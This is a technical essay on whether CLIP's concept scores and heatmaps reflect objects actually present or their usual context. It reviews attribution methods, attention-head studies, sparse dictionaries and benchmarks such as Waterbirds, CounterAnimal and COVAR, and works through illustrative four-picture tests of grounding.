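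The weight belongs to the head and stays the same for every photo. This matters when the thing is absent. Suppose two heads contribute to "tree" in the horse photo, which has no tree:

| | Weight | Value for "tree" | Object part | Context part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.8 | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.002 |
| Head B | 0.2 | 0.030 | 0.006 | 0.024 |
| Total | | 0.040 | 0.014 | 0.026 |

CHILI reduces the value for "tree" from 0.040 to 0.014, but the "object" part is still positive even though the image contains no tree. The label "object" describes where these heads usually respond, and isn't evidence that they responded to a tree in this image.

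Kazmierczak and colleagues repeated the single-photo comparison with the object part alone. AUC rose from 0.495 to 0.596 on ImageNet, from 0.485 to 0.533 on CUB, and from 0.550 to 0.587 on MonumAI. The original scores were near chance, and even at an AUC of 0.596, a photo without the part still scores higher than one with it about 40% of the time.

CHILI did better at outlining things that were in the photo. The average overlap rose from 57.1% with the undivided map to 60.2% for whole objects in ImageNet, and from 46.2% to 47.7% for parts. A method can improve on this test without getting better at recognising that something is absent.

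They also built bottleneck models from the object scores. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 73.55% to 72.80% on ImageNet, from 74.67% to 74.34% on MonumAI, and from 65.05% to 64.90% on CUB. They take the small loss on CUB as a sign that the model relies mostly on the birds themselves. It could also mean that the object scores still contain most of the contextual information, which would fit the AUC of 0.533. Accuracy alone can't show which explanation is right, because a bottleneck model can classify well even when its concept scores don't track the concepts.

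### Heads that link a background to a class

A head that responds to water may be correctly detecting water in the photo, but it becomes a problem when water raises the score for "waterbird" whatever the bird is. *Debiasing CLIP* (Yeo, Mao and colleagues, 2025) looks for the heads responsible using Waterbirds photos in which bird and background don't match, such as a landbird over water. It separates the photos CLIP classified correctly from those it got wrong, then identifies the heads in each group that most affect the choice between the two classes. Heads that stand out more among the errors are candidates for the misleading link between background and bird, while those that stand out more among the correct answers are candidates for recognising the bird.

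Yeo and colleagues conclude that the heads identified from the errors hold the association between a background and a class, while other heads recognise the background and the class themselves. When the task was to name the background instead of the bird, removing the heads identified from the errors did much less damage than removing another set that the group had found by searching for background heads. Removing them also had little effect when CLIP had to name both the bird and the background.

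They also had GPT-4o write captions for the photos and computed how much each caption word contributed to the match with a given set of heads. Bird heads gave the most relevance to words about birds, and background heads to words about habitats. The association heads gave relevance to both. This connects the heads to caption words more directly than the other studies here do, but the evidence is limited to words about birds and their habitats in machine-written captions.

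To correct CLIP, the group replaced the output of the association heads with its average and strengthened the directions in the bird heads that separate the two classes. ViT-L/14's accuracy on its worst group rose from 44.5% to 74.6%. Strengthening those directions contributed more than removing the association heads, so the full gain doesn't measure how much harm those heads did. When the group removed the same heads for CounterAnimal, a test with photos of 45 kinds of animal in less common surroundings, accuracy rose only from 66.1% to 66.3%. Heads that link water with waterbirds may have little to do with other links, such as the one between snow and polar bears.

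A similar head could link fields with "tree". It would raise the "tree" score for the horse photo, and its heatmap would probably be bright on the grass. But association and background may not be separate for every kind of cue. Yeo and colleagues found that the heads for gender were also the heads for its association with occupations.

### How a dictionary word can fill a gap

SpLiCE rebuilds the image vector from a few dictionary words, so a word's weight depends on which other words are available. Bhalla and colleagues took the dictionary from the most common words and two-word phrases in a large set of web captions, after removing near-duplicates. After subtracting the averages and rescaling, they look for weights $w$ that minimise

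$$\lVert Cw - z\rVert^2 + 2\lambda \sum_k w_k \qquad \text{with every } w_k \ge 0$$

where $z$ is the image vector and each column of $C$ is a word's vector. The first term rewards an accurate match. The second is a penalty that keeps most weights at zero.

Two words count as near-duplicates only if their vectors have a cosine above 0.9, so the dictionary can contain both "field" and "tree" even if their vectors point in fairly similar directions. Suppose the cosine between them is 0.6, the photo of the treeless field has a cosine of 0.80 with "field" and 0.72 with "tree", and $\lambda$ is set to 0.2. These cosines are invented for illustration.

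With "field" as the only word, the best weight is 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60. The weighted "field" vector accounts for 0.60 × 0.6 = 0.36 of the photo's match with "tree", which leaves 0.72 − 0.36 = 0.36. Adding a word improves the result if its leftover match is greater than $\lambda = 0.20$, so "tree" is added. Fitting both words together gives a weight of 0.45 to "field" and 0.25 to "tree". None of this requires a tree in the photo. "Tree" gets its weight because it matches something in the photo that "field" doesn't cover, such as the light or the long grass.

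If we now add "meadow" to the dictionary and its vector matches the photo exactly, its cosines with "field" and "tree" are 0.80 and 0.72, so the near-duplicate rule keeps it. The best solution gives "meadow" a weight of 0.80 and the other two words zero. The "tree" concept has disappeared from the explanation, even though the photo and the vector for "tree" haven't changed.

A strong association with "field" doesn't always give "tree" a weight. If their cosine were 0.9, the leftover match would be 0.72 − 0.54 = 0.18, which is below the penalty, so "tree" would stay at zero. The words to be careful with are those that are related to the main concept but also match part of what it leaves out.

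With real images, even the correct components can leave much of the image's vector unexplained, and such words can fit what remains. Bhalla and colleagues placed pairs of ImageNet pictures on a blank canvas, one in the top left corner and one in the bottom right, and tried to rebuild the combined image's vector from the vectors of the two originals. The rebuilt vector had an average cosine of 0.76 with the true one. Squaring 0.76 gives about 0.58, so the two originals left around 42% of the true vector's squared length unexplained.

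The full dictionary has the same limitation. By cosine similarity, SpLiCE's reconstructions were often no closer to the image vector than reconstructions from random vectors, though they were much better for classifying images. Bhalla and colleagues attribute the low similarity to visual details that don't correspond to any concept. That may be right, but the fitting procedure will use "tree" whenever it improves the match, whether the image contains a tree or only such details.

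### Learned components and their labels

*From What to How* starts with directions found by a sparse autoencoder rather than with words. The autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild CLIP's class-token vector from a large set of learned components, using only a few for each image. The study trained it on ImageNet with 30,000 components, at most 64 of them active at a time.

Each component's relevance to a text is an estimate of how far the CLIP score $s$ would fall if the component were switched off:

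$$R_j = a_j\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial a_j}$$

The activation $a_j$ measures how strongly the component is present in the image vector. If a component has an activation of 3 and a gradient of 0.01, its relevance is 0.03.

Relevance can be negative even for a component that matches the text. Apart from scaling factors, and assuming that one small term is negligible, $R_j$ is the activation multiplied by

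$$\cos(v_j, t) - s\,\cos(v_j, v)$$

where $v_j$ is the component's direction in CLIP's shared space. Suppose the photo scores 0.25 with "tree", and a component has a cosine of 0.20 with "tree" and 0.90 with the photo. The result is 0.20 − 0.225 = −0.025. The component matches "tree" to some extent, but it takes up so much of the image vector that strengthening it would turn the vector away from "tree". A plain list of the concepts that are active in a photo would hide this.

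Components have no names, so the researchers labeled them. For each component, they averaged the image vectors of the pictures that activated it most, and chose the label that matched this average best after subtracting its match with an empty text. They then searched for components with high relevance but a low semantic match, which affect the score although none of the expected labels fits them well. In the treeless horse photo, a component that responds to pasture could be highly relevant to "tree" but match the word poorly, so this search would flag it.

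The rule depends on the labels being right. Another CLIP-type model computes the semantic match, and it may have learned the same associations. If most of a component's top pictures show trees in fields, the component could be labeled "tree" even if it responds to the fields, and the rule would miss it. Many components are also hard to label. For ViT-L/14, most of the 17,455 components examined had top pictures that didn't look much alike.

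A second rule flags a component when it is far more relevant in a wrongly high-scoring photo than it usually is for the class. With this rule and a manual check, the researchers found 232 causes of error in ViT-B/16. Of these, 57 were misleading visual associations, 76 involved words with several meanings (such as "crane"), 78 involved compound nouns (such as "Egyptian cat"), and 21 involved writing in the picture. So when a concept score seems to come from an absent object, the label's wording is worth checking as well as the background.

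The study also compared using CLIP with a text probe, which scores each photo against the class name, and with a linear classifier, which learns its weights from labelled photos. Text probes were less affected by misleading visual associations but did worse with ambiguous words and with writing in the picture. The test photos included 50 known artifacts of the ImageNet dataset, which may have put classifiers trained on that dataset at a disadvantage.

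This result matters for concept bottleneck models because their last step is usually a trained linear classifier. Even if CLIP's score for "tree" depends only modestly on fields, training can give a large weight to whatever part of that score helps predict the class.

A melanoma classifier shows how much a trained model can depend on such a cue. The researchers trained it on image vectors from a CLIP model for skin photos. Two of the most relevant components responded to a red or pink tint in the background, and accounted for 4.9% and 2.8% of the relevance. When the researchers added red to the test images, accuracy fell from 80.5% to 59.9% on melanomas and rose from 68.1% to 82.8% on other lesions. The classifier had learned to treat redness as a sign that a lesion was harmless. The shares of relevance look small for an effect this large, but adding red may also have changed other components.

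### When a concept lands on its object

*Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result. Its method, EZPC, learns a matrix that turns both the image vector and the class-name vector into lists of concept values. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products to get the class score. The matrix starts as the text vectors of the concepts, and training keeps it close to them while making the class scores behave like CLIP's.

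To test whether concepts land in the right place, the group applied the same matrix to vectors for small regions of the image. They used photos of one bird, the indigo bunting, with outlines that separate bird from background:

| Measure | "A blue-gray body" | "A red face" |
|---|---|---|
| Brightest point falls on the bird | 96.7% | 1.7% |
| Share of activation on the bird | 50.7% | 3.1% |
| Overlap of the brightest 10% with the bird | 42.3% | 1.9% |

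The large difference between the two columns is good evidence that these maps respond to the concept, because a map that highlighted the bird regardless of the concept would have given similar figures in both. This result also contrasts with the reversed patch maps in earlier studies.

But this test covers only one kind of bird and two concepts, and the percentages are consistent with a sample of only about 60 photos. The outline covers the whole bird, so the test can't show whether the relevance for "a blue-gray body" falls on the body or on the head. "A red face" is also easy to reject, because indigo buntings don't have one and nothing in their usual surroundings suggests one. A harder test would be "a branch" in photos where the bird sits on a wire, which is more like "tree" in an empty field.

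EZPC's explanations of whole photos show why the harder test matters. For a photo of the sea, the ten strongest concepts included "a hammock" and a paddleboard, neither of which was visible. Ozdemir and colleagues acknowledge that such concepts reflect the class rather than the particular photo. For the cardinal, a red bird, the concepts included "a pack of dholes", which are wild dogs. Multiplying the photo's concept values by the class name's probably contributes to this, because the class name's values are the same for every photo. If "hammock" has a high value for the word "sea", even a moderate value for the photo can put it near the top.

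EZPC's choice of concepts also depends on a training setting that balances matching CLIP's predictions against staying close to the original concept vectors. Putting 100 times more weight on CLIP's predictions raised a combined accuracy measure from 0.682 to 0.692, close to CLIP's 0.693, but brought unrelated concepts into the explanations. EZPC therefore uses the less accurate setting for most datasets. Its products add up exactly to the class score it computes, so they explain EZPC faithfully, but they explain CLIP only as far as the two models agree. On the full ImageNet, the accuracy gap between them was wider, with EZPC at 0.481 and CLIP at 0.530.

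### Three misreadings of "tree"

Suppose a bottleneck model classifies the treeless horse photo as "pasture". Its explanation lists "tree" among the main concepts and includes a heatmap that is bright along the horizon.

A concept value for "tree" shows that the image vector matches the word to some degree, which isn't enough to conclude that the model detected a tree. The match could come from the class of the scene, as it did for tails, or "tree" could be filling a gap because no better word was available. The match could also come from writing in the photo. One of the SpLiCE examples from Bhalla and colleagues lists the text on a sign among the concepts, so a sign reading "Tree Farm" could have the same effect as a tree. Summaries of a whole class are even less informative about a single photo. In the CIFAR100 image collection, "swimwear" was among the ten most common concepts for the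 class "woman". Bhalla and colleagues looked through the 600 pictures and counted at least 70 that showed women in bikinis or underwear, or partly undressed.

Another mistake is to conclude that the prediction used the tree, which assumes that there is a tree and that the listed contribution made a difference. If "tree" has a weight of 20 and a score of 0.19, its contribution is 3.8. But if the average photo scores 0.18 for "tree", it gets 3.6 from the same concept, so only 0.2 is particular to this photo. Removing the concept and classifying the photo again is a better check. When Bhalla and colleagues set the SpLiCE weights for "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero, accuracy at recognising glasses fell from 88% to 69%, while accuracy at recognising gender fell only from 97% to 96%. Recognising glasses clearly depended on those weights. The same test with "tree" could show that the prediction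 used the "tree" value, but not that the value came from a tree. Testing that requires changing the photo, as in the experiment that added red to the skin images.

A third mistake is to read the heatmap as showing that the tree concept is located on the horizon. As with other rescaled maps, the bright area may contribute little. Suppose the 49 patches add up to a "tree" value of 0.014, and the brightest patch accounts for 0.003. More than three-quarters of the value then comes from the rest of the photo. A reader can cover the bright area and score the photo for "tree" again. If the score hardly changes, the bright area doesn't explain it.

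## Tests that separate grounding from co-occurrence

Four pictures are enough to test whether CLIP's response to "tree" depends on trees or on fields: a tree in a field, a tree somewhere else, a field without a tree, and a scene with neither.

### Four pictures and what to subtract

In the first example of such a table, the tree and the field each added 0.04 whatever else was in the picture. In practice, what one adds may depend on the other. Suppose CLIP gives the word "tree" these scores, which are also invented:

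| | Field | Studio |
|---|---|---|
| Tree visible | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| No tree | 0.22 | 0.17 |

The object effect is what the tree adds to the score. It is 0.24 − 0.22 = 0.02 in the field and 0.21 − 0.17 = 0.04 in the studio. The context effect is what the field adds, which is 0.22 − 0.17 = 0.05 without a tree and 0.24 − 0.21 = 0.03 with one. The interaction is the object effect in the usual context minus the object effect outside it:

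$$(0.24 - 0.22) - (0.21 - 0.17) = -0.02$$

A negative interaction means that the tree and the field partly duplicate each other's contribution. The tree adds less to the score when the field is present because the field has already raised it.

These numbers show grounding, but the treeless field still outscores the tree in the studio, so a photo search for "tree" would return the treeless field first. The measured effect of the object also depends on the setting. Testing only in the studio would give 0.04, twice the effect in the field, where a caption writer is likely to mention a tree that isn't there.

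Scoring another word, such as "boat", on the same four pictures is a useful check. If removing the tree from the field lowers the score for "boat" by 0.01, then perhaps half of the 0.02 drop for "tree" comes from a change that affects words in general.

Peng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition*, write the same idea as a formula. They split the vector of an image with object $x$ and context $z$ into parts, so that its score with text $t$ becomes

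$$S = e(x)\cdot t + e(z)\cdot t + r(x,z)\cdot t + \text{residual}$$

The terms $e(x)$ and $e(z)$ are average image vectors for the object and the context, and $r$ is their interaction. Peng and colleagues note that the context term stays above zero even for images that show only a background, and treat this as a source of hallucination. That alone is weak evidence, because nearly any text scores above zero with nearly any image. The four-picture test avoids this problem by subtracting the score of the picture with neither the tree nor the field.

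They also argue that training strengthens the interaction between things that often occur together. If so, the interaction between "tree" and a field could be positive, unlike in the table.

### A real example with birds

Waterbirds, the benchmark that pastes birds onto land or water backgrounds, comes close to this design. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) gives the accuracy of an OpenAI CLIP model for each combination. With only two classes to choose from, every landbird that CLIP gets wrong is one it calls a waterbird, so the accuracies convert into the share of pictures that CLIP calls "waterbird":

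| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 88.3% | 70.1% |
| Landbird | 9.5% | 0.9% |

Changing the bird shifts the share by 78.8 percentage points on water and 69.2 on land. Changing the background shifts it by 18.2 points for waterbirds and 8.6 for landbirds. On average, the bird's effect is more than five times the background's. This result is far better than the one for parts such as tails, for which Kazmierczak and colleagues found that class membership mattered much more than whether the part was visible.

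The bird test is easier in one respect, because every picture contains a bird. It shows that CLIP can tell one kind of bird from another, but not that CLIP can notice when a bird is missing. Results also vary between models and prompts. Across four versions of CLIP, Peng and colleagues report accuracies between 34.6% and 52.5% for the worst combination of bird and background, compared with 70.1% here.

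The interaction in the table is 78.8 − 69.2 = +9.6 points. But percentages leave little room for change near 0% and 100%. Converting them to log-odds, which have no such limits, gives a bird effect of 4.3 on water and 5.6 on land, so the interaction becomes negative. Calculating an interaction from CLIP scores is safer than calculating it from accuracies, and its sign is weak evidence if a change of scale reverses it.

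### CounterAnimal and the limits of matched photographs

Using real photographs for the four pictures avoids editing, but the photographs will also differ in other ways. CounterAnimal is the best-known attempt to measure CLIP's dependence on backgrounds this way. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, collected photos from iNaturalist, a wildlife photo-sharing site, and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They used one version of CLIP to find the backgrounds on which it recognised each animal best ("easy") and worst ("hard"). They kept 45 animals for which the two accuracies differed by more than 5 points, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photos.

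CLIP recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% on grass. For vultures, accuracy fell from 87.8% against the sky to 41.8% among trees. Sky seems to help CLIP recognise vultures, but we can't tell from these results whether its response to the word "sky" depends on visible sky.

Choosing the groups by a model's own accuracy exaggerates the gap for that model. The ViT-B/32 that Wang and colleagues used lost 30.2 points between the easy and hard photos, while three other ViT-B/32 models with different training data lost between 22.2 and 24.2. The remaining gap is still large, and it also appears in much bigger models, such as OpenAI's ViT-L/14, which fell from 85.4% to 70.3%. Models trained only on ImageNet lost less, which suggests that the hard photos aren't simply harder for every model.

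But a vulture against the sky is probably flying, while one among trees is probably perched and partly hidden. The gap therefore reflects pose and visibility as well as background. CounterAnimal also has no photos of the usual background without the animal, so it covers only the top row of the four-picture table.

### Removing the object

Editing a single photo keeps the pose, lighting and rest of the scene the same. To remove a tree, the tester outlines it, usually with some margin, and an inpainting program fills the hole with a plausible background. CLIP then scores both versions against "tree". *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk* (2018), which predates CLIP, used this kind of editing to remove objects around the one to be recognised, and found that classification and segmentation models often changed their predictions.

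*Inst-Inpaint* (2023) comes close to running the test on CLIP. It presents a model that removes objects on request, and evaluates the results by comparing CLIP similarities before and after the removal. In its example, the similarity falls from 30.68 to 23.66, a drop that would be about 0.07 on the usual scale. This is a single selected example, so it doesn't show how large the drop typically is.

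Another problem is that *Inst-Inpaint* counts a fall in similarity as a successful removal, which assumes that CLIP's score depends on the object. A test of grounding can't assume this, so it has to confirm that the object is gone without using CLIP. *CLIPAway* (2024), which uses the same kind of grading on COCO photos, crops each photo to the object's box before CLIP scores it. This is sensible for grading a removal program, but the crop leaves out most of the surroundings, so it can't show how CLIP scores a whole photo of a treeless field.

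According to *CrimEdit* (2025), ordinary inpainting models often put an unwanted object where the removed one was, and prompts such as "empty" or "background" often fail to prevent this. A model trained on photos of trees in fields could easily replace a removed tree with another tree. Some newer models train on pairs of photos taken with and without an object, so they also learn to remove its shadow and reflection.

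Traces left after an object is removed can keep it recognisable. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) excludes edited scenes in which a car has been removed but the red glare of its taillights remains. Similarly, if "tree" still scored 0.22 after the tree was removed, the cause might be its shadow on the grass rather than the field.

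Editing an image can itself change the score. *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (2025) controls for this. After removing an object, it paints in other objects, including one of the same kind in one version. Suppose the original photo scores 0.240 for "tree", the version with the tree removed scores 0.220, and a version with a new tree painted in scores 0.235. Removing the tree then lowers the score by 0.015 relative to another edited image, and the remaining 0.005 of the drop comes from editing or from differences between the two trees.

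*Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* checks that the new object is visible by asking LLaVA a yes-or-no question. LLaVA-1.5 uses CLIP's image encoder. If the version used in COOCo does too, it could share CLIP's mistakes and answer that a tree is visible because the image shows a field. A person or a model with an unrelated image encoder would be a better check.

### Replacing the background

The cells outside the usual context need images of the same tree in different surroundings. Waterbirds changes the surroundings by pasting birds onto new backgrounds, which leaves visible edges and often mismatched lighting. Filling the background with grey keeps the object's pixels intact, but the resulting image is unlike almost anything in CLIP's training data.

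*Object-Only Is Not Context-Free* (2026), a study of searching for objects in photo collections, deals with this by using two kinds of replacement. It fills everything outside the object with grey in one condition and with a random COCO scene in another, then searches the same unedited collection each time. If both change the results in the same direction, the likely cause is the loss of the original background. If only the grey version changes them, the grey itself may be the cause. Random scenes have their own problems, since a few will contain trees.

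In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) separate an image into its objects and classify each one without its surroundings. In one version, they turn the background grey, crop the picture to the object and enlarge it. Accuracy improved on every benchmark with misleading backgrounds that they tried, and reached 100% in some cases on UrbanCars, a set of car pictures with varied surroundings. This shows that CLIP-type models can often recognise an object once its surroundings are removed.

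However, cropping also makes the object larger, which could improve accuracy even if the background had no effect. The result also depends on which object is chosen. One of Rubinstein and colleagues' methods picks the region that gives the correct label the highest probability. They use it to measure what good masks could achieve and don't recommend it for practical use. If someone used it to look for a tree in a treeless photo, it would return whichever region looked most like a tree.

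Peng and colleagues work on the image vector instead of editing the image. They divide the vector into contributions from patches, treating patches that match one of the class names as the object and the others as background. They then combine the object with contexts from other images and subtract part of the background's own score. With contexts from a collection of scene photos, this method raised ViT-B/32's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 34.6% to 79.2%.

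On UrbanCars, the method's best version raised ViT-B/16's accuracy from 82.0% to 89.6% with familiar surroundings and from 37.2% to 48.0% with an unfamiliar background. The gap shrank only from 44.8 to 41.6 points, so most of the improvement had little to do with the background. The method is also poorly suited to testing the word "tree" on an image without one, because it would count the patches that best match the word as the tree, even if they showed grass.

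### Cluster-based Concept Importance

Another way to remove a region is to stop CLIP from using it. *Concept Regions Matter* does this with a method called Cluster-based Concept Importance (CCI). It sorts an image's patches into seven groups with similar vectors. In the horse photo, one group might cover the sky, another the horse's body and another the grass. CCI then blocks attention to one group at a time and measures how far the CLIP score falls. If $s$ is the original score and $s_k$ the score with group $k$ blocked, the group's importance is

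$$w_k = \frac{s - s_k}{\sum_j (s - s_j)}$$

For a treeless photo, this can show where the score for "tree" comes from. If blocking a group lowers the score, that group must be context, since there is no tree to block. But the formula's division can make small effects look large, so the raw changes are easier to interpret. Suppose blocking the grass lowers the score by 0.010, blocking the horse raises it by 0.006, blocking the sky raises it by 0.002, and blocking any other group changes nothing. The net drop is 0.002, and dividing by it gives weights of 5, −3 and −1.

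*Concept Regions Matter* describes applying the blocking in every layer, but its supplement describes applying it only in the last. By the last layer, other patches already contain information from the grass, so blocking only there would leave some of the grass's influence in place and make the grass look less important than it is.

To test whether CCI finds the regions CLIP uses, the researchers replaced the most important pixels with random noise, about 0.5% of the image at a time, until they had altered about half of it. They also ran the test in reverse, revealing the most important pixels first on a blank canvas. The table gives the area under the accuracy curve for ViT-B/16, using the correct labels for ImageNet:

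| Test | Better result | Grad-ECLIP | CCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, deletion | Lower | 0.246 | 0.181 |
| ImageNet, insertion | Higher | 0.384 | 0.418 |
| COCO image retrieval, deletion | Lower | 0.125 | 0.065 |
| COCO image retrieval, insertion | Higher | 0.158 | 0.181 |

CCI did better on all four tests, especially deletion. Some of the advantage may come from how closely the method resembles the test. CCI ranks whole regions by how removing them affects CLIP, so deleting the top-ranked regions quickly removes an entire object, whereas deletion guided by a scattered map leaves enough of the object to recognise. Noise also makes the pictures unnatural. In a separate study, 41 participants preferred CCI's maps in 91.2% of comparisons, but this measures how sensible the maps look, not whether CLIP uses the highlighted regions.

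### Which errors come from the background

*Concept Regions Matter* also uses CCI to sort CLIP's mistakes. The researchers made a map for the wrong label that CLIP chose, then used outlines from a segmentation program to check whether the map overlapped more with the foreground or the background. For foreground errors, GPT-4o judged whether the correct and predicted classes look alike, as chimpanzees and siamangs do. The paper calls errors between look-alikes fine-grained confusions.

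On CounterAnimal, CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy photos and 46.6% of the hard ones. CCI attributed 6.23% of the mistakes on easy photos and 7.26% of those on hard photos to the background, or about 2.0% and 3.4% of all photos in each group. Background errors therefore account for only about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point difference in error rate. Around 60% of the mistakes on CounterAnimal were fine-grained confusions.

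This is a good reason not to attribute CounterAnimal's whole gap to the background, but it may understate the background's role. On grass, CLIP might label a polar bear as another kind of bear while the map stays on the animal. Under CCI, this would count as a foreground error, even if CLIP would label the same bear correctly on snow. The only way to tell whether the background caused the error is to change the background.

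### COVAR

COVAR, the benchmark introduced with CCI, makes such changes to 50 ImageNet photos from each of 33 classes. An image-editing model placed the object in each photo against 20 backgrounds, including a beach, a living room and a blue sky with clouds, which gave 33,000 pictures. Each picture also has 11 more versions, made by changing the object's size, viewpoint, position or orientation or by cropping, for a total of 396,000.

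Changing the backgrounds lowered ViT-B/16's accuracy by an average of 23.8 points compared with the original photos. The drop ranged from almost nothing for some classes to more than 50 points for others. Some of the loss may come from changes the editing model made to the objects. People rated the edited pictures an average of 4.86 out of 5 for preserving the object, but CLIP might react to changes that people overlook. Editing each photo to give it a new background of its usual kind would help measure this.

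In *Concept Regions Matter*, the background-driven figures are shares of the errors. Multiplying them by the error rate shows how common these errors are among all pictures. The last column below is calculated this way for OpenAI's ViT-B/16:

| Pictures | Accuracy | Background-driven share of errors | Background-driven errors, share of all pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| New backgrounds | 52.2% | 15.6% | 7.5% |
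| Also flipped left to right | 52.3% | 13.8% | 6.6% |
| Also seen from a new viewpoint | 26.1% | 16.8% | 12.4% |
| Also changed in size | 25.0% | 33.9% | 25.4% |

Accuracy is almost the same for changes in viewpoint and size, but changes in size lead to about twice as many background-driven errors, a difference that accuracy alone would not show. The researchers conclude that viewpoint changes don't increase reliance on the background, because the share of errors driven by the background hardly changes. As a share of all pictures, however, these errors rise from 7.5% to 12.4%. An unfamiliar view may make the object harder to recognise, which would make CLIP more dependent on the background but also cause many other errors.

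The result for size needs careful interpretation. To shrink an object, the researchers placed the original picture on a canvas up to eight times as large and had a program fill in the rest. If that factor applies to each side, a picture that filled CLIP's 224-pixel input would become 28 pixels wide, smaller than a single patch in ViT-B/32. The object would then have almost no detail, and most of what CLIP processed would be generated background.

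Larger models were generally more accurate on COVAR, but the share of their errors driven by the background wasn't consistently smaller. The researchers suggest that carefully selected training data reduces reliance on the background, but the evidence is mixed. With ViT-L/14 and new backgrounds, the share was 15.7% for a model trained on the selected DataComp collection and 17.1% for OpenAI's model. With ViT-B/32, it was 23.6% for the DataComp model and 14.0% for OpenAI's, which also used slightly smaller images.

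COVAR could provide a version of the four-picture test, although it has no pictures of backgrounds alone and so can't show how a scene scores without an object. For "airship", it has 50 pictures of airships in the sky, 1,600 of other things in the sky, 950 of airships elsewhere and 30,400 of other things elsewhere. Comparing the average CLIP score for "airship" across these groups would give an object effect, a context effect and an interaction. *Concept Regions Matter* reports predictions and errors instead of these averages.

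*From What to How* makes a related comparison with unedited photos. It separately measures how well CLIP distinguishes true examples of a class from misleading photos and from photos of unrelated classes. Some of the misleading photos show a typical context without the object, so the difference between the two results partly reflects the context effect. Larger versions of CLIP did better on both measures.

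### An early test of scenes and their objects

In 2021, Cafagna, van Deemter and Gatt (2021), in *What Vision-Language Models 'See' when they See Scenes*, had already edited both captions and images to study how CLIP connects scenes with objects. Each photo had one caption listing its objects and another naming the type of place, such as a baseball field. They removed noun phrases from the object captions, covered the mentioned objects in the photos with grey boxes, and recorded which caption CLIP preferred. They used two datasets, ADE20k and HL1K. These are the percentages of cases in which CLIP preferred the object caption:

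| Change | ADE20k | HL1K |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 95.7% |
| Noun phrases removed | 22.0% | 67.2% |
| Objects covered | 74.9% | 71.2% |
| Both | 68.4% | 63.3% |

Removing noun phrases made CLIP favour the scene caption more often in both datasets. Covering objects raised the preference for object captions on ADE20k but lowered it on HL1K. Cafagna and colleagues describe only the rise and conclude that CLIP recognises scenes by their objects. The drop on HL1K would be expected if CLIP matched object captions to visible objects. The comparison is also imperfect because they left out photos in which their detector found no matching object.

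A further test provides better evidence. They covered the one, two or three objects most typical of a scene, such as skateboards, benches and kites for a park. As they covered more objects, CLIP matched the photo less strongly with the scene description. But covering more objects also hides more of the photo. Placing grey boxes of the same size elsewhere in the photo would have shown how much of the decline this caused.

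### What each kind of evidence excludes

The kinds of evidence people offer for grounding differ in how many other explanations they exclude. This table orders them from weakest to strongest for a word such as "tree":

| Evidence | What it excludes | What could still explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Positive relevance | Very little, especially if the method drops negative values | The field, nearby words, or the part of the score that all words share |
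| A plausible heatmap | Relevance spread evenly over the photo | Rescaling, or regions that are bright for any word |
| Relevance inside the object's outline | Relevance that mostly falls elsewhere | A large outline, or information that attention brought in from the surroundings |
| A lower score after replacing the word | Anything that affects both words equally | A replacement that suits the scene less well |
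| A lower score after removing the object but keeping its context | The context, if the edit leaves it unchanged | Editing marks, or other changes made with the removal |

For a photo of a tree in a field, "hedge" is a better replacement word than "boat" because it suits a field about as well as "tree" does. But even a good replacement leaves the photo unchanged, so it can't show what would happen if the tree were removed.

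This order holds only if each test is done well, since a careless removal can be worse evidence than a careful comparison of words. A test against chance, such as the shuffled-caption null that Yoshai and Shaked used, would rank near the bottom because a real association with fields would also pass it.

A hallucinated word has no object in the photo to remove, so the equivalent test is to add one. For the word "tree", this means adding a tree to one copy of the photo and a bush of the same size to another. The bush shows how much of the rise in the score for "tree" any new plant would cause. If both raise the score by 0.02, CLIP is responding to greenery.

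### Why "sky" is hard to test

Removing a tree uncovers more of the field or the sky, so what the edited photo should look like is fairly clear. Nothing lies behind the sky, so removing it means inventing a replacement. A wooded hillside would keep the scene outdoors but add trees. A brick wall would turn the field into a yard, and a ceiling would bring the horse indoors. If "sky" scores 0.21 on the original photo, 0.20 with a hillside and 0.17 with a wall, the object effect is 0.01 or 0.04, depending on the replacement. Using several replacements shows how much the effect varies.

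The rest of the photo also contains signs of the sky, such as sunlight on the horse's back, bright grass, and a pond that may reflect the clouds. Removing them all would change nearly every pixel, but leaving them would keep evidence of an open sky in a picture that is supposed to have none. COVAR doesn't solve this problem. One of its backgrounds is a blue sky, but its beach, desert and savanna pictures probably show sky too, and its living room differs from them in almost every other way.

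Cropping can remove the sky from the horse photo without adding invented content. Cutting the top two rows of patches does this if the horizon is level, but it also makes the horse larger when CLIP resizes the picture. Cutting two rows of grass from the bottom enlarges the horse by the same amount and keeps the sky. If the score for "sky" falls by 0.025 after the first cut and by 0.005 after the second, about 0.02 of the fall is due to losing sky rather than grass. Photos taken from the same spot with the camera tilted down by different amounts would allow a similar comparison, and would also show whether the score falls gradually as less sky remains in view.
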